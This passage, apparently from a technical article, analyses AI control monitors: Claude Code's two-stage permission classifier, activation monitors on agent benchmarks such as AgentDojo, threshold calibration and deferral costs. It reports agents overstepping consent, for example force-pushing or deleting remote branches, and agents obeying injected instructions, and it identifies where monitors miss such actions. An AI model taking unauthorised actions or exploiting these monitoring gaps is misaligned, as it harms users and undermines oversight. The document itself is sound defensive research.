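Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding cancers that would not otherwise have become interval cancers, which surface between screenings. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced between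 screenings, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82.

Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Koch and colleagues found that 41.9% of screen-detected cancers with an earlier mammogram on file had already scored 10 at the previous round. A high score on an apparently healthy mammogram is therefore sometimes an early detection, and a study that follows women for only two years will count it as a false positive.

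The trial can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the markings and scores that radiologists saw. Radiologists also made the final recall decisions. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of that group. As a result, the AI group had just seven more false-positive recalls than the control group (772 compared with 765). Deferral to a trusted model includes no such review, so every false positive from the monitor would lead to deferral.

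## Claude Code's permission classifier: two stages, two operating points

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a second automated check to do part of the work that radiologists do after a flag. The agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it originally asked for permission before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, often without paying close attention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described using a classifier instead to review actions that could do real damage, such as shell commands, before the agent carries them out.

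The classifier is a language model (Sonnet 4.6 at the time). Its first stage is a fast filter that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If the filter clears the action, the agent goes ahead. If the filter flags it, the same model rereads the same text, reasons step by step and decides whether to block the action.

Dangerous actions correspond to attacks and ordinary ones to honest outputs, although the agent usually means no harm. Many of these dangerous actions are *overeager*, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it also tried to delete the copies on a remote server.

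### A knee in a deployed system

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had either refused at the time or flagged later, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | FPR | Overeager actions missed | Overeager actions caught | Synthetic leaks missed | Synthetic leaks caught |
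|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 93.4% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 83% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

Joining these points to each other and to the corners gives the slopes:

| Range of FPR | Slope, overeager actions | Slope, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4% | 208 | 236 |
| 0.4% to 8.5% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 8.5% to 100% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier detects 83% of overeager actions. Raising that rate to 8.5% increases detection by about 10 percentage points. If every false positive sent a task to a trusted model with a quality gap of 0.3, the 0.4% rate would reduce usefulness by 0.0012, and the increase to 8.5% would reduce it by another 0.024.

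These two points come from different classifiers, not from one classifier at two thresholds. The model outputs a yes or no rather than a suspicion score, and Anthropic made it less likely to block by changing the instruction and letting it reason. Operators could reach any point on the line between the two by choosing at random which flagged actions get the reasoning check, but nobody has measured how either classifier would perform at other settings.

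### How much 52 actions can show

The full system missed nine of 52 actions, or 17%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from 9% to 30%, so the system might catch anywhere from 70% to 91% of such actions.

The fast filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52 actions, because three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it could be an average over several runs, since a language model can answer differently each time.

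The two points therefore differ by only five or six actions, so the slope between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.8. That range includes 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the fast filter's extra false positives are justified, even if both kinds of error matter equally.

The steep first slope is much more certain. A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions is about 40 false positives, which gives an interval from 0.3% to 0.5%. Even at the unfavorable ends of both intervals, the first slope would be about 130.

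The 52 overeager actions may not be typical, however. Someone had to notice each one, so the set could leave out those that are hardest to recognize.

### How a second stage steepens the curve

Let α₁ and *R*₁ be the fast filter's false and true positive rates. Let α₂ and *R*₂ be the shares of flagged honest actions and flagged dangerous actions that the reasoning check also rejects. Both stages have to object, so the rates multiply:

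$$\alpha = \alpha_1\alpha_2, \qquad R = R_1R_2.$$

Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter flags about 850 and the reasoning check clears about 810 of those, so α₂ is 4.7%. For overeager actions, *R*₂ is 89%. The filter flags overeager actions at 11 times the rate of ordinary ones, and the reasoning check multiplies that ratio by 19, which gives the slope of 208.

This arrangement also uses little compute, because the slow reasoning runs on fewer than a tenth of ordinary actions. But the reasoning check doesn't run on actions the filter clears, so however good it is, the system can't catch more than the 93.4% of overeager actions that the filter flags. It therefore makes sense to tune the filter for few misses and leave the false positives to the reasoning check.

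A stricter setting of the fast filter would also have reduced false positives, but under the equal-spread bell-curve model it would have missed more overeager actions and leaks than the two stages together. The filter's *d* is 2.9 for overeager actions and 3.5 for leaks, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 for both stages. At a 0.4% false positive rate, the filter alone would catch only 59% of overeager actions, while both stages catch 83%. Reasoning seems to have raised the curve even though it used the same text as the filter.

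But that conclusion depends on honest and overeager actions having equally wide spreads of scores. If the scores for overeager actions spread about 2.3 times as widely, a single pair of bell curves would fit both operating points, and the second stage would be equivalent to a stricter threshold. Running the fast filter with a less cautious instruction would show whether that is the case.

### Danger is easier to recognize than consent

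Both the fast filter and the full system miss overeager actions three to four times as often as synthetic leaks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It sometimes treated a request like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. It also sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

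Some users want a force-push, so an overeager one looks much like honest work in another session. The same overlap occurs in the mixture of honest outputs that resemble attacks. Far fewer users want confidential data sent to an unknown destination. The comparison is imperfect because the leaks were synthetic and may have been more obvious than real ones.

The overlap also depends on what the classifier reads. A version that Anthropic showed only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its actions made performance on the overeager set worse, possibly because the agent's account of its actions biased the classifier's decision.

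In a test where users' instructions left consent unclear, the classifier did no better than random blocking. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the scope or risk of the work is not. Across the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so its true positive rate (29.7%) was slightly below its false positive rate. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. But operators whose users often give vague instructions shouldn't expect the trade-off curve measured on Anthropic's own traffic.

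Sometimes nothing in the text separates the two kinds of action. The same clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request and the same command. An approver that reads only the text has the same evidence for both twins, so apart from chance it blocks them equally often, and its ROC curve is the diagonal. The safety model TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of each group.

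Giving a general-purpose language model more of the conversation made it stricter rather than better at telling harmful commands from safe ones. When Wu and colleagues showed it the full dialogue instead of the command alone, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the model what had changed. With that evidence, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of safe twins.

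Asking a model to predict the effects instead reduced harm just as well, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Approval depended on what the command did, which a prediction left uncertain.

Anthropic has since given its own classifier more of this kind of information. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier's input now includes whether unsaved work exists before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and whether code is about to go to a public or private repository. After changes of this kind, the miss rate on attacks written by the AI safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic doesn't give the false positive rates before and after, so some of the improvement could come from a more cautious classifier.

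### When a false alarm costs one retry

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, and no weaker model takes over. Anthropic says a false positive means a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another route.

A cheaper false positive lowers the target slope and moves the best operating point to the right. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and compare a handover that costs 0.3 of a task with a retry that costs 0.01. With the slopes for overeager actions, the best choices are:

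| Best choice | Harm of one dangerous action if a false positive costs 0.3 | Harm if it costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | Less than 1.4 tasks | Less than 0.05 tasks |
| Both stages | 1.4 to 233 tasks | 0.05 to 7.8 tasks |
| Fast filter alone | 233 to 4,150 tasks | 7.8 to 138 tasks |

If a dangerous action does as much harm as losing 100 tasks, operators should use both stages when a block leads to a handover, but when it leads only to a retry, they should drop the reasoning check and block everything the fast filter flags. For figures above the highest in the table, the rule is to block every action, which amounts to not using the agent.

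Anthropic uses both stages anyway, and one good reason is that retries are only a minor burden when there are few of them. *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, says that auto mode pauses and asks the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A completely harmless session would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 reviewed actions at a false positive rate of 8.5%, and about 5,000 at 0.4%. Each pause requires the user's attention, and auto mode exists largely to let the agent work for hours without it.

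False positives could also cluster. If the agent needs to take an action that the classifier wrongly flags, its next attempt may look just as suspicious, so three blocks in a row will occur more often than the average rate implies.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five out of six blocks by the full system would still be false positives. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions would have at least one block even if every action were safe.

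Unlike deferral, a retry leaves the same agent in charge. This is reasonable when the agent has overstepped while trying to help. If the model might be attacking deliberately, operators may prefer to hand the task to the trusted model and accept lower-quality work.

### A comparison with human approvers

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, after comparing it with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

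The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved and that testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
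| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier alone.

The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Some of that decline could be a selection effect, if the testers who got through the most requests were also the ones who clicked fastest.

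The experiment measured only true positive rates, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. In normal use, people reject about 3% of permission requests, so their false positive rate is probably no higher than that. If the testers behaved the same way, their *d* was about 0.8. For auto mode, the closest false positive rate we have is the 0.4% from March, which suggests its advantage comes from better discrimination and not just greater caution. But the classifier has changed since then, and the documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as its default model.

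The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's main weakness is judging consent in ambiguous cases. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

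The study also provides little information about careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who check every action closely, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Data from real use agrees with the experiment but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so flagging more harmless sessions in one mode would lower that mode's percentage.

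## Four agent benchmarks: why AUC does not predict the curve

Claude Code's permission classifier reads text, while an *activation monitor* reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, the monitor adds very little computation. Researchers usually report the quality of these monitors as an AUC, which is often above 0.9.

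Operators also need a threshold, which an AUC doesn't provide. In an audit from October 2026, Gao fixed thresholds for activation monitors on four benchmarks and then measured what they caught. At thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate to 5%, monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases, while another with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of 38 positive cases.

No model in these benchmarks attacks on purpose. The positive cases take the place of attacks, and the other cases take the place of honest outputs:

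| Benchmark | Positive cases | When the monitor reads | Honest cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure (MUP) | Messages about high-stakes situations | When the message arrives | 69 |
| LASR | Requests that a small Llama model will refuse | Before the model answers | 372 |
| AgentDojo | An agent obeys a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output | Before the agent's next step | 100 |
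| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent fails a task in a customer-management web app | Before each browser action | 23 |

AgentDojo is closest to deferral, because its positive cases are harmful actions that the agent hasn't yet taken.

The MUP benchmark comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The paper's best monitor had an average AUC above 0.95 on development data, but on test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes messages at a 1% false positive rate. This is not very surprising, because with equal-spread bell curves an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to 50% safety at that rate.

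### How many honest cases a threshold needs

Gao set each threshold using honest cases that the monitor had not seen in training, aiming for 95% confidence that the actual false positive rate was within a *budget* of 5% or 10%.

A threshold that meets the budget on a sample can still exceed it on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and chose the loosest threshold that gave a false positive rate of at most 5% on each one. The true false positive rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds.

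A stricter threshold gives more confidence, and the strictest one that the data can offer is the highest of the *m* honest scores. Its true false positive rate exceeds α only if all *m* scores happen to miss the top share α of the honest distribution. Each score does so with probability 1 − α. To keep the chance of this at δ or less, operators need

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

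With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives these minimums:

| False positive budget | Honest cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that even a score that separates the two classes must meet this requirement. A perfect monitor with 23 honest calibration cases would still have no certified threshold at 5%.

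Operators with only the minimum 59 honest scores lose some safety. A new honest output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it scores above the highest of the 59 one time in 60. The average false positive rate is therefore 1.7%, about a third of the 5% budget. At that rate, the bell-curve monitor with *d* = 3 has 81% safety, compared with 91% at the full 5%. With 372 honest cases, as on LASR, operators can set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score. The average rate is then 3.2%, which gives the same monitor 87% safety.

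### Where the four benchmarks fall on the curve

The table below converts Gao's results into safety and usefulness, assuming the untrusted model's honest work is worth 0.9 and the quality gap is 0.3. The MUP and LASR monitors combine text and activations, while the other two use only activations.

| Benchmark | AUC | Budget | Actual FPR | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% | 0.898 |
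| MUP | 0.957 | 10% | 2.3% | 74% | 0.893 |
| LASR | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% | 0.893 |
| LASR | 0.935 | 10% | 9.1% | 78% | 0.873 |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.900 |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 10% | 18.7% | 53% | 0.844 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 5% or 10% | No threshold | 0% | 0.900 |

Gao set a minimum of 80% detection at both budgets before looking at these operating points. No monitor reached it, but the reasons differ.

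LASR's curve rises steeply to 72% safety, with an average slope of 30, but between the two budgets the slope is only 0.94. It flattens because about a fifth of the refused requests score much like ordinary ones. More calibration data wouldn't reduce this overlap. When Gao dropped the confidence margin and aimed directly for 5%, the activation monitor still caught only 75%.

Although MUP looks similar in the table, its slope between the two budgets is still about 6, so the curve hasn't reached its knee. The operators would gain from a looser threshold, but 69 honest cases are too few to certify one. Extending the line through the two points, in standard-deviation units, gives about 80% safety at an actual false positive rate of 5%. The estimate is rough because the rates suggest a test set of 302 honest messages, which would make 0.7% only two false positives. Gao attributes MUP's result to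 modest overlap, but the small calibration set seems to matter at least as much.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor never raises an alarm only because there are too few calibration cases. The benchmark has 23 honest cases, and even a 10% budget requires at least 29. The monitor's safety and false positive rate are therefore both zero.

On AgentDojo, the activation monitor caught two of 38 positive cases at the 5% budget, because most of them scored no higher than the top honest cases. At the 10% budget, it caught 20, but the false positive rate was nearly twice what the threshold was supposed to allow.

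The evidence is strongest for LASR and weakest for AgentDojo. AgentDojo had only one type of attack and 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required. Both AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and activations from one of its layers. Gao fixed the procedure for these two benchmarks before the test, but had already looked at earlier results on MUP and LASR. Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor did almost as well on the other 762, catching 71% of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 2.1%.

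The four benchmarks aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from the audit how often activation monitors fail. Activation monitors can also be useful without meeting Gao's standard. At the 5% budget, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% on MUP and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

### A high AUC with nothing caught

AUC is the average height of the ROC curve, so false positive rates below 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to it. A monitor that caught no attacks at false positive rates up to 5% and every attack above that would have an AUC of 0.95, but it would provide no safety to operators who had to keep the rate within 5%.

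The AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over the whole request comes close to this, with an AUC of 0.922. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget, with no false positives at either. It caught so few despite its high AUC partly because Gao ran each case ten times. The AUC compares single attempts, but the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in most of the cases. The monitor in the results table, which uses activations from the last token of the request, has a case-level AUC of 0.803.

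AUC can also underestimate safety. If honest and attack scores followed bell curves of equal spread, LASR's AUC of 0.935 would give 57% safety at a false positive rate of 2.4%, but the monitor reached 72%. AUC overestimates safety on AgentDojo, where the same assumption and an AUC of 0.803 would give 62% safety at a false positive rate of 18.7%, but the monitor reached 53%.

Monitors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the same budget. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer would fail. Counting the words and word fragments the agent produced gave an AUC of 0.802. Combining this count with several other signals gave 0.828, which was not a significant improvement. But at a 20% budget, their alarm based on several signals caught 56% of failures, while an alarm based on the count caught 38%. They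 calculated the AUCs from finished runs, whereas an alarm has to go off before the run ends.

Run length can inflate an AUC too. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, tested one that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. All 262 failed runs had timed out at 220 steps, so long runs were easy to identify as failures, but stopping a robot at step 219 would save almost nothing. Controlling for length cut this monitor's AUC from 0.979 to 0.637.

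If the AUC includes so many irrelevant thresholds, developers could train the monitor on the relevant ones instead. Gao tried this on LASR by retraining the activation monitor to maximize the area under the curve only between false positive rates of 0% and 10%:

| LASR activation monitor at the 10% budget | AUC | FPR | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.934 | 8.7% | 78% | 0.874 |
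| Training on FPRs up to 10% | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81% | 0.880 |

The retrained monitor is better on both axes, but anyone choosing between the two by AUC would have rejected it. The experiment was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results. A separate version aimed at the 5% budget cut detection there from 72% to 57%, possibly because a narrower range leaves fewer honest examples to learn from, though the audit doesn't test this. The experiment shows that selecting by AUC can lead to the wrong monitor, but it doesn't provide a dependable way to train a better one.

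### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and the monitor can score every one. If any flagged step sends the whole task to the trusted model, usefulness depends on the false positive rate per task. Suppose that the monitor flags each honest step with probability *p*, independently of the others. It flags none of *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

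$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a 5% false alarm rate per step, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If the quality gap is 0.3, this reduces average usefulness by 0.12, compared with 0.015 for a single-step task.

Operators can lower the rate per step to compensate, but this reduces safety. The last column below gives the chance that the *d* = 3 monitor flags the attack step, assuming there is exactly one.

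| Steps in the task | False alarms per task at 5% per step | Rate per step that keeps false alarms to 5% per task | Chance of flagging the attack at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 58% |

Operators therefore need a lower false positive rate per step on longer tasks, which moves them left on the ROC curve, where a heavy tail of high honest scores reduces detection the most. If 5% of honest steps scored like attacks, as in the earlier mixture example, the chance of flagging the attack in a ten-step task would be only about 10%.

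Real steps are rarely independent. If the same odd feature of a task makes every step look suspicious, the false alarms fall in the same tasks and the rate per task stays at 5%. If no two steps ever trigger an alarm in the same task, the rate per task rises to 50% for ten steps. Gao points out that operators can't tell these situations apart from the rate per step, however many steps they test.

The solution is for operators to calibrate on whole tasks, by taking the highest score from each honest task and setting the threshold on those maximums. But each task then gives only one calibration case. The ST-WebAgentBench test produced 2,237 scored actions, but they came from so few kinds of task that only 28 had an honest outcome to measure.

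AgentDojo's ten attempts per case had a similar effect. In a later analysis, Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case. At the 5% budget, the monitor that reads text caught five of 14 positive cases, compared with two of 38 with ten attempts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a system that retries tasks may need a different threshold from one that doesn't.

### When honest scores shift after calibration

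At the 10% budget on AgentDojo, the activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 honest calibration scores, so four scores were above it. In the test, 14 of 75 honest cases (18.7%) scored above it. The text monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 of 75 (20%). If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more cases would exceed the activation monitor's threshold in about one in 570 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the higher rate in the test.

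Gao doesn't identify the cause. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, and the test tasks may have looked more suspicious. Deferral reduces usefulness by 0.056 instead of the 0.03 operators had planned for.

Other studies have found larger shifts. *RESCUE* reports a robot monitor that ranked failures well, but a threshold set to give 5% false alarms in validation gave 26.5% in the test. When Kumar and colleagues gave their desktop agent a stronger planning model and left the monitor unchanged, the false alarm rate tripled. The AUC was still 0.717, so the scores were still somewhat useful, but the old threshold no longer worked. They conclude that operators should recalibrate whenever they change the agent.

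A shift in honest scores is easy to notice. When attacks are rare, the share of tasks that the monitor flags nearly equals the false positive rate. Operators who expected to defer on 10% of tasks but were deferring on 19% would see the difference after about a hundred tasks. They could then raise the threshold, but that would reduce safety. They couldn't detect a shift in attack scores this way, because they don't know which unflagged outputs are attacks.

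### All the alarms in one kind of task

AgentDojo groups its tasks into suites, one of which simulates the workplace chat service Slack. At the 5% budget, every positive case the monitors caught and both of the text monitor's false positives were in the Slack suite. The text monitor's false positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

With deferral, people using the agent for Slack tasks would get the weaker model about five times as often as the overall rate implies, while every attack in the other suites would go through. Setting a separate threshold for each suite could spread the alarms more evenly, but each threshold would need 59 honest cases from its suite for a 5% budget. The benchmark is far too small for this, since the Slack rate of 14.3% is two of 14 cases.

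Group differences also appear in the desktop study. At a 10% budget, Kumar and colleagues caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. The failures they missed tended to end quickly, without the repetition and hesitation that their monitor detects.

### What a calibrated alarm guarantees

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) describes a calibrated alarm for text that a model is still writing. The monitor scores the text at each step and raises an alarm as soon as a score crosses a fixed threshold. Any alarm during a safe sequence counts as a false alarm, so the calibration already accounts for false alarms adding up over the steps.

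The method offers two kinds of guarantee. The stronger one is the kind Gao used, which keeps the true false alarm rate within the budget with, for example, 95% confidence. The weaker one keeps it within the budget on average over all the calibration sets that operators might have drawn. If a share *r* of *n* honest calibration sequences cross the threshold, the weaker guarantee requires

$$\frac{n\,r+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

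If calibration produces no false alarms, 19 honest sequences are enough for a 5% budget, and 59 are enough for the stronger guarantee. The 23 cases from ST-WebAgentBench would therefore have been enough to set a threshold at their highest score, but there would have been a 31% chance (0.95²³) that the true false positive rate at that threshold was above 5%.

These guarantees work as intended when calibration and test data come from the same source. Kumar and colleagues, who used the stronger kind, randomly split their successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The test rate exceeded the budget in 2.0% to 6.5% of the splits, depending on the budget, which is close to the 5% the method allows. The AgentDojo thresholds relied on the same mathematics, but their calibration and test data did not match.

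A guarantee on false alarms implies nothing about how many attacks the monitor catches, since even a monitor with random scores could have such a guarantee. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the weaker guarantee, with a 10% false-alarm budget, for monitors on four agent benchmarks. On average, the monitors detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

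Schirmer and colleagues also found that detection depended on the score. False alarms stayed within the budget on two collections of harmful text. A classifier trained for the purpose caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one collection, while a general safety classifier caught less than 80% in the other. When they monitored a model's solutions to math problems with a budget near 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. Using the solver's confidence in its own words as the score caught only about half.

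The method can guarantee the miss rate instead, which operators worried mainly about attacks might prefer. They would calibrate on attacks, choose the highest threshold that still catches enough of them and accept the resulting false positive rate. But this guarantee holds only if future attacks resemble those in the calibration set, which operators of an untrusted model can't assume. They can keep checking a false positive rate against new honest work, but they have no constant supply of new attacks for checking a miss rate.

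## Model cascades: what deferral costs when the flagged tasks are the hard ones

Operators who keep the false positive rate within budget still don't know how much usefulness they lose, because the loss depends on which honest tasks the monitor flags. The calculations so far have assumed that the quality gap is unrelated to the suspicion score.

To drop that assumption, let *g* be the gap on an individual task. Only flagged honest tasks lose quality, so usefulness is

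$$u = U_1 - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{honest and flagged}\,].$$

Suppose the untrusted model's honest work is worth 0.9 on average and the trusted model's 0.7, so the average gap is 0.2. If the monitor flags 5% of honest tasks and the gap on those is also 0.2, the operators lose 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the gap on the flagged tasks is 0.5, they lose 0.025, and if it is 0.05, they lose 0.0025.

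The table applies all three cases to the bell-curve monitor with *d* = 3. In the "hard" column, the highest-scoring 5% of honest tasks have a gap of 0.5 and the other 95% have a gap of 0.184. In the "easy" column, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.208. The overall average is 0.2 in both columns.

| FPR | Safety | Usefulness, same gap everywhere | Usefulness, top 5% hard | Usefulness, top 5% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
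| 1% | 75% | 0.898 | 0.895 | 0.8995 |
| 5% | 91% | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.8975 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| 20% | 98.5% | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

All three cases have the same ROC curve, and their safety–usefulness curves start and end at the same points but differ in between. At a usefulness of 0.895, safety is 75% if the top-scoring tasks are hard, 85% if the gap is constant and 93% if those tasks are easy.

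When the top-scoring tasks are hard, the curve also has a dent at a false positive rate of 5%. Giving up 0.001 of usefulness raises safety by 0.31 points just before that rate and by 0.84 points just after it, when the gap drops to 0.184. The operators could do better by releasing some of the flagged hard tasks and deferring on more of the others, even though the ROC curve is concave and a threshold is the best way to use the score to detect attacks.

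### Weighting each false positive by its gap

The best rule for a single output depends on both models. If the output is an attack with probability *p*, and an attack does harm *h*, deferring avoids an expected harm of *ph* and loses an expected (1 − *p*)*g* of quality. The operators should therefore defer when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{g}{h}.$$

If an attack would do harm equal to the value of 100 tasks, and an output has a 1 in 500 chance of being an attack, the expected harm from accepting it is 0.2 of a task's value. Developers should defer if the trusted model's work would be worse by less than about that amount. They should accept an equally suspicious output if the trusted model would do that task much worse.

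The curve can take this into account if the operators replace the false positive rate with the share of the total gap that the flagged tasks account for:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{honest and flagged}\,]}{U_1 - U_0}.$$

Usefulness is then *U*₁ − α_g(*U*₁ − *U*₀), as in the original mapping. In the hard case, 5% of honest tasks account for 12.5% of the gap, so the operators lose as much usefulness as they would at a 12.5% false positive rate with a constant gap. A few high-scoring tasks with large gaps therefore flatten the start of the curve, much as extra honest outputs with high scores would. *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (Fawcett, 2006) adapts ROC graphs to errors whose severity differs from case to case, which critics had said the graphs couldn't handle.

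Knowing the gap helps even when the gap is unrelated to the suspicion score. Suppose the gap is 0.02 on half of the tasks and 0.38 on the other half, one output in 1,000 is an attack, and each attack does as much harm as losing 100 tasks. With *d* = 3 on both halves, the best single threshold gives 89.8% safety and loses 0.0084 of usefulness. A separate threshold for each half gives 91.7% safety and loses 0.0066. The operators then defer on 17% of honest tasks in the first half, where the trusted model is nearly as good, and on 2.6% in the second half, where it is much worse. Safety on the second half is only 85%, however, so the advantage shrinks or disappears if most attacks are on those tasks.

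Amazon researchers found a similar problem in a system that generates product attributes. *Improving cascade routing for structured attribute generation with heterogeneous confidence* reports that a single confidence threshold for all attributes raised the precision of the generated values but lowered recall. Separate thresholds for different families of attributes balanced quality and cost better. The best version sent low-confidence values to another model but kept the first model's decisions to leave an attribute blank.

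### Cascades already measure the gap on deferred tasks

The Amazon system is a *model cascade*, in which a small model tries each input first and a larger model takes over the ones that the small model is unsure about. Deferral here raises quality instead of lowering it, but if the small model has accuracy *p*ₛ and the operators defer a share *r* of inputs, the accuracy of the cascade is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = p_s + r\,\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{deferred}\,],$$

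which has the same form as the equation for usefulness. Dividing the rise in accuracy by *r* gives the average gap on the deferred inputs, which is the number that operators of a trusted model need.

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, compare each measured deferral curve with two others. One is the straight line of random deferral, and the other is an ideal curve, which comes from deferring only inputs that the small model gets wrong. With *p*ₗ for the large model's accuracy, it is

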